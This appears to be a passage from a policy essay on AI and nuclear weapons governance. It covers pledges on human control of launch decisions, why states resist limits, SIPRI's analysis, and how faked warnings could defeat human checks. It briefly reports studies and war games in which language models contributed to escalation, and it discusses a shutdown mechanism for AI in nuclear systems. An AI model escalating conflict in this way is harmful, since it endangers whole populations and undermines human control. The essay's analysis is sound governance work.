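Governments have made the most progress on human control of launch decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces the main commitments. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented a joint paper on responsible practices to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In September 2024, the same three countries and Pakistan endorsed a document from an international summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

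With China, that makes five of the nine nuclear-armed states, or "just over half", as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write in SIPRI's June 2025 paper. According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons by October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces did say in December 2024 that replacing people in the launch decision was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. That objection could disappear as the technology improves.

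These promises also differ in scope. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include the judgement that a radar track is a missile. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could honour it while a model did all the detection and assessment, as long as the president made the final decision.

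Countries without nuclear weapons have pushed for a broader discussion. In 2023, Austria and others warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation". Before the 2026 NPT review conference, a group called the Stockholm Initiative warned that biased data, design flaws and misuse of AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons.

Boulanin and colleagues thought the only UN forum suitable for such talks was the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly has since adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Its resolutions can help set norms, but they do not bind governments.

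The separate talks on autonomous weapons, which Boulanin and colleagues used to show how hard it is to regulate military AI, have moved slowly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows broad support for action. In November 2026, states at the talks committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

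Transparency has improved mainly at a general level. The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI strategy warns of "machine-speed escalation", but when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence replied in 2025 only that research on the risks was under way. Su and colleagues report that several nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but they find no direct link yet between AI and efforts to make launch on warning work. They think states are more committed to launch on warning than before.

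### Why governments resist limits

Military advantage is the most obvious reason. A government that expects to fight at machine speed does not want to accept a limit that its rival might ignore, and this fear is reasonable when nobody can verify a ban. Su and colleagues also report Russia's position that talks on rules are premature because countries lack a common understanding of the technology. That is partly true, but they are unlikely to develop one without talks.

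American officials have a more technical objection. For conventional weapons, they prefer "human judgment" to "human control" because nobody can steer a missile at every moment from launch to impact. The United Kingdom likewise says that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. These points are fair for missiles in flight, but they don't show that a government can't specify what an officer must check before reporting a nuclear attack.

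India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT, which makes it harder to involve them in discussions held under the treaty. Israel's policy of not acknowledging its nuclear weapons is a further obstacle.

Some resistance comes from countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues say that a sentence on human control was removed from a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023 after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. These officials privately worried that insisting on a human decision would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person ordered it.

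### How SIPRI's view has changed

In 2020 SIPRI's researchers were already worried about conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer made this the main subject of SIPRI's June 2025 paper. They focus on entanglement, the use of the same satellites, sensors or networks for both nuclear and conventional operations. The United States, for example, uses its early-warning satellites to detect both conventional and nuclear attacks. An AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent such a cyberattack.

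Su and colleagues give two recent examples of conventional attacks on or near nuclear forces. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, reportedly with AI-based guidance, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Neither case led to nuclear use, which suggests that governments can show restraint even under these conditions. AI may have made little difference in the Indian case, since an equally fast missile with older guidance would have left Pakistan just as little time.

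SIPRI has also become more critical of calls for human control that do not specify what it requires. Its March 2025 paper, by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, examined how governments were approaching AI and nuclear weapons. Drawing on that paper, Su and colleagues observe in the October report that international discussions have been limited and have centred on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also ask what such control requires. Governments have not settled which actions must be left to humans, or whether a person must approve each step or may supervise and intervene. Su and colleagues want governments to answer these questions separately for warning, targeting and advice to leaders, and to support their answers with safety standards and testing.

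They are also more concerned about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and cite studies and war games in which these models contributed to escalation. They argue that the shortage of data on nuclear crises "compels reliance" on such models, but this does not follow, because language models have no records of nuclear war to learn from either, and a government can decide not to use them.

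Their newer proposals include an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, covering any autonomous vehicle that could carry a nuclear warhead, and a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems. The mechanism could stop a malfunctioning model from contributing to a launch. But an attacker who triggered it in an early-warning system could cause the country to miss a real attack, the false negative that Saalman says Chinese analysts fear.

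### The limits of a human decision

A person can reject a false warning only if something about it seems wrong. Petrov's five missiles and the changing missile counts of June 1980 looked odd, but both errors were accidents. Someone faking an attack would choose a believable number of missiles and flight path, and a moment when leaders already expected war.

Suppose, in another example with invented numbers, that officers wrongly accept only one in 100 false alarms caused by random faults, because most of these look odd, but accept half of the false alarms that an attacker has designed to convince them. The human check is then 50 times weaker against deception than against accidents. The good record of people like Petrov is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with a skilled adversary. Su and colleagues quote two analysts, Saltini and Pan, who say that without benchmarks and rules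 to support them, commitments to human control are "little more than an illusion of safety".

The best reply is that people can look for evidence outside the system that raised the alarm. To fool them, an attacker might have to deceive infrared satellites and ground radars at once and make the apparent attack plausible in the political situation. Officers can ask for the raw data, as they did in 1979, and a leader can call the other government or decide to wait. Removing people from the process would only help the attacker, who would then have to deceive just the machines.

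This is a good argument for keeping people in the decision, but it depends on their having independent information and enough time to use it. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack can wait for better evidence. If a government believes it must launch within ten minutes, and one model has combined all its sensor data into an assessment, its leader may have no other evidence to check it against.
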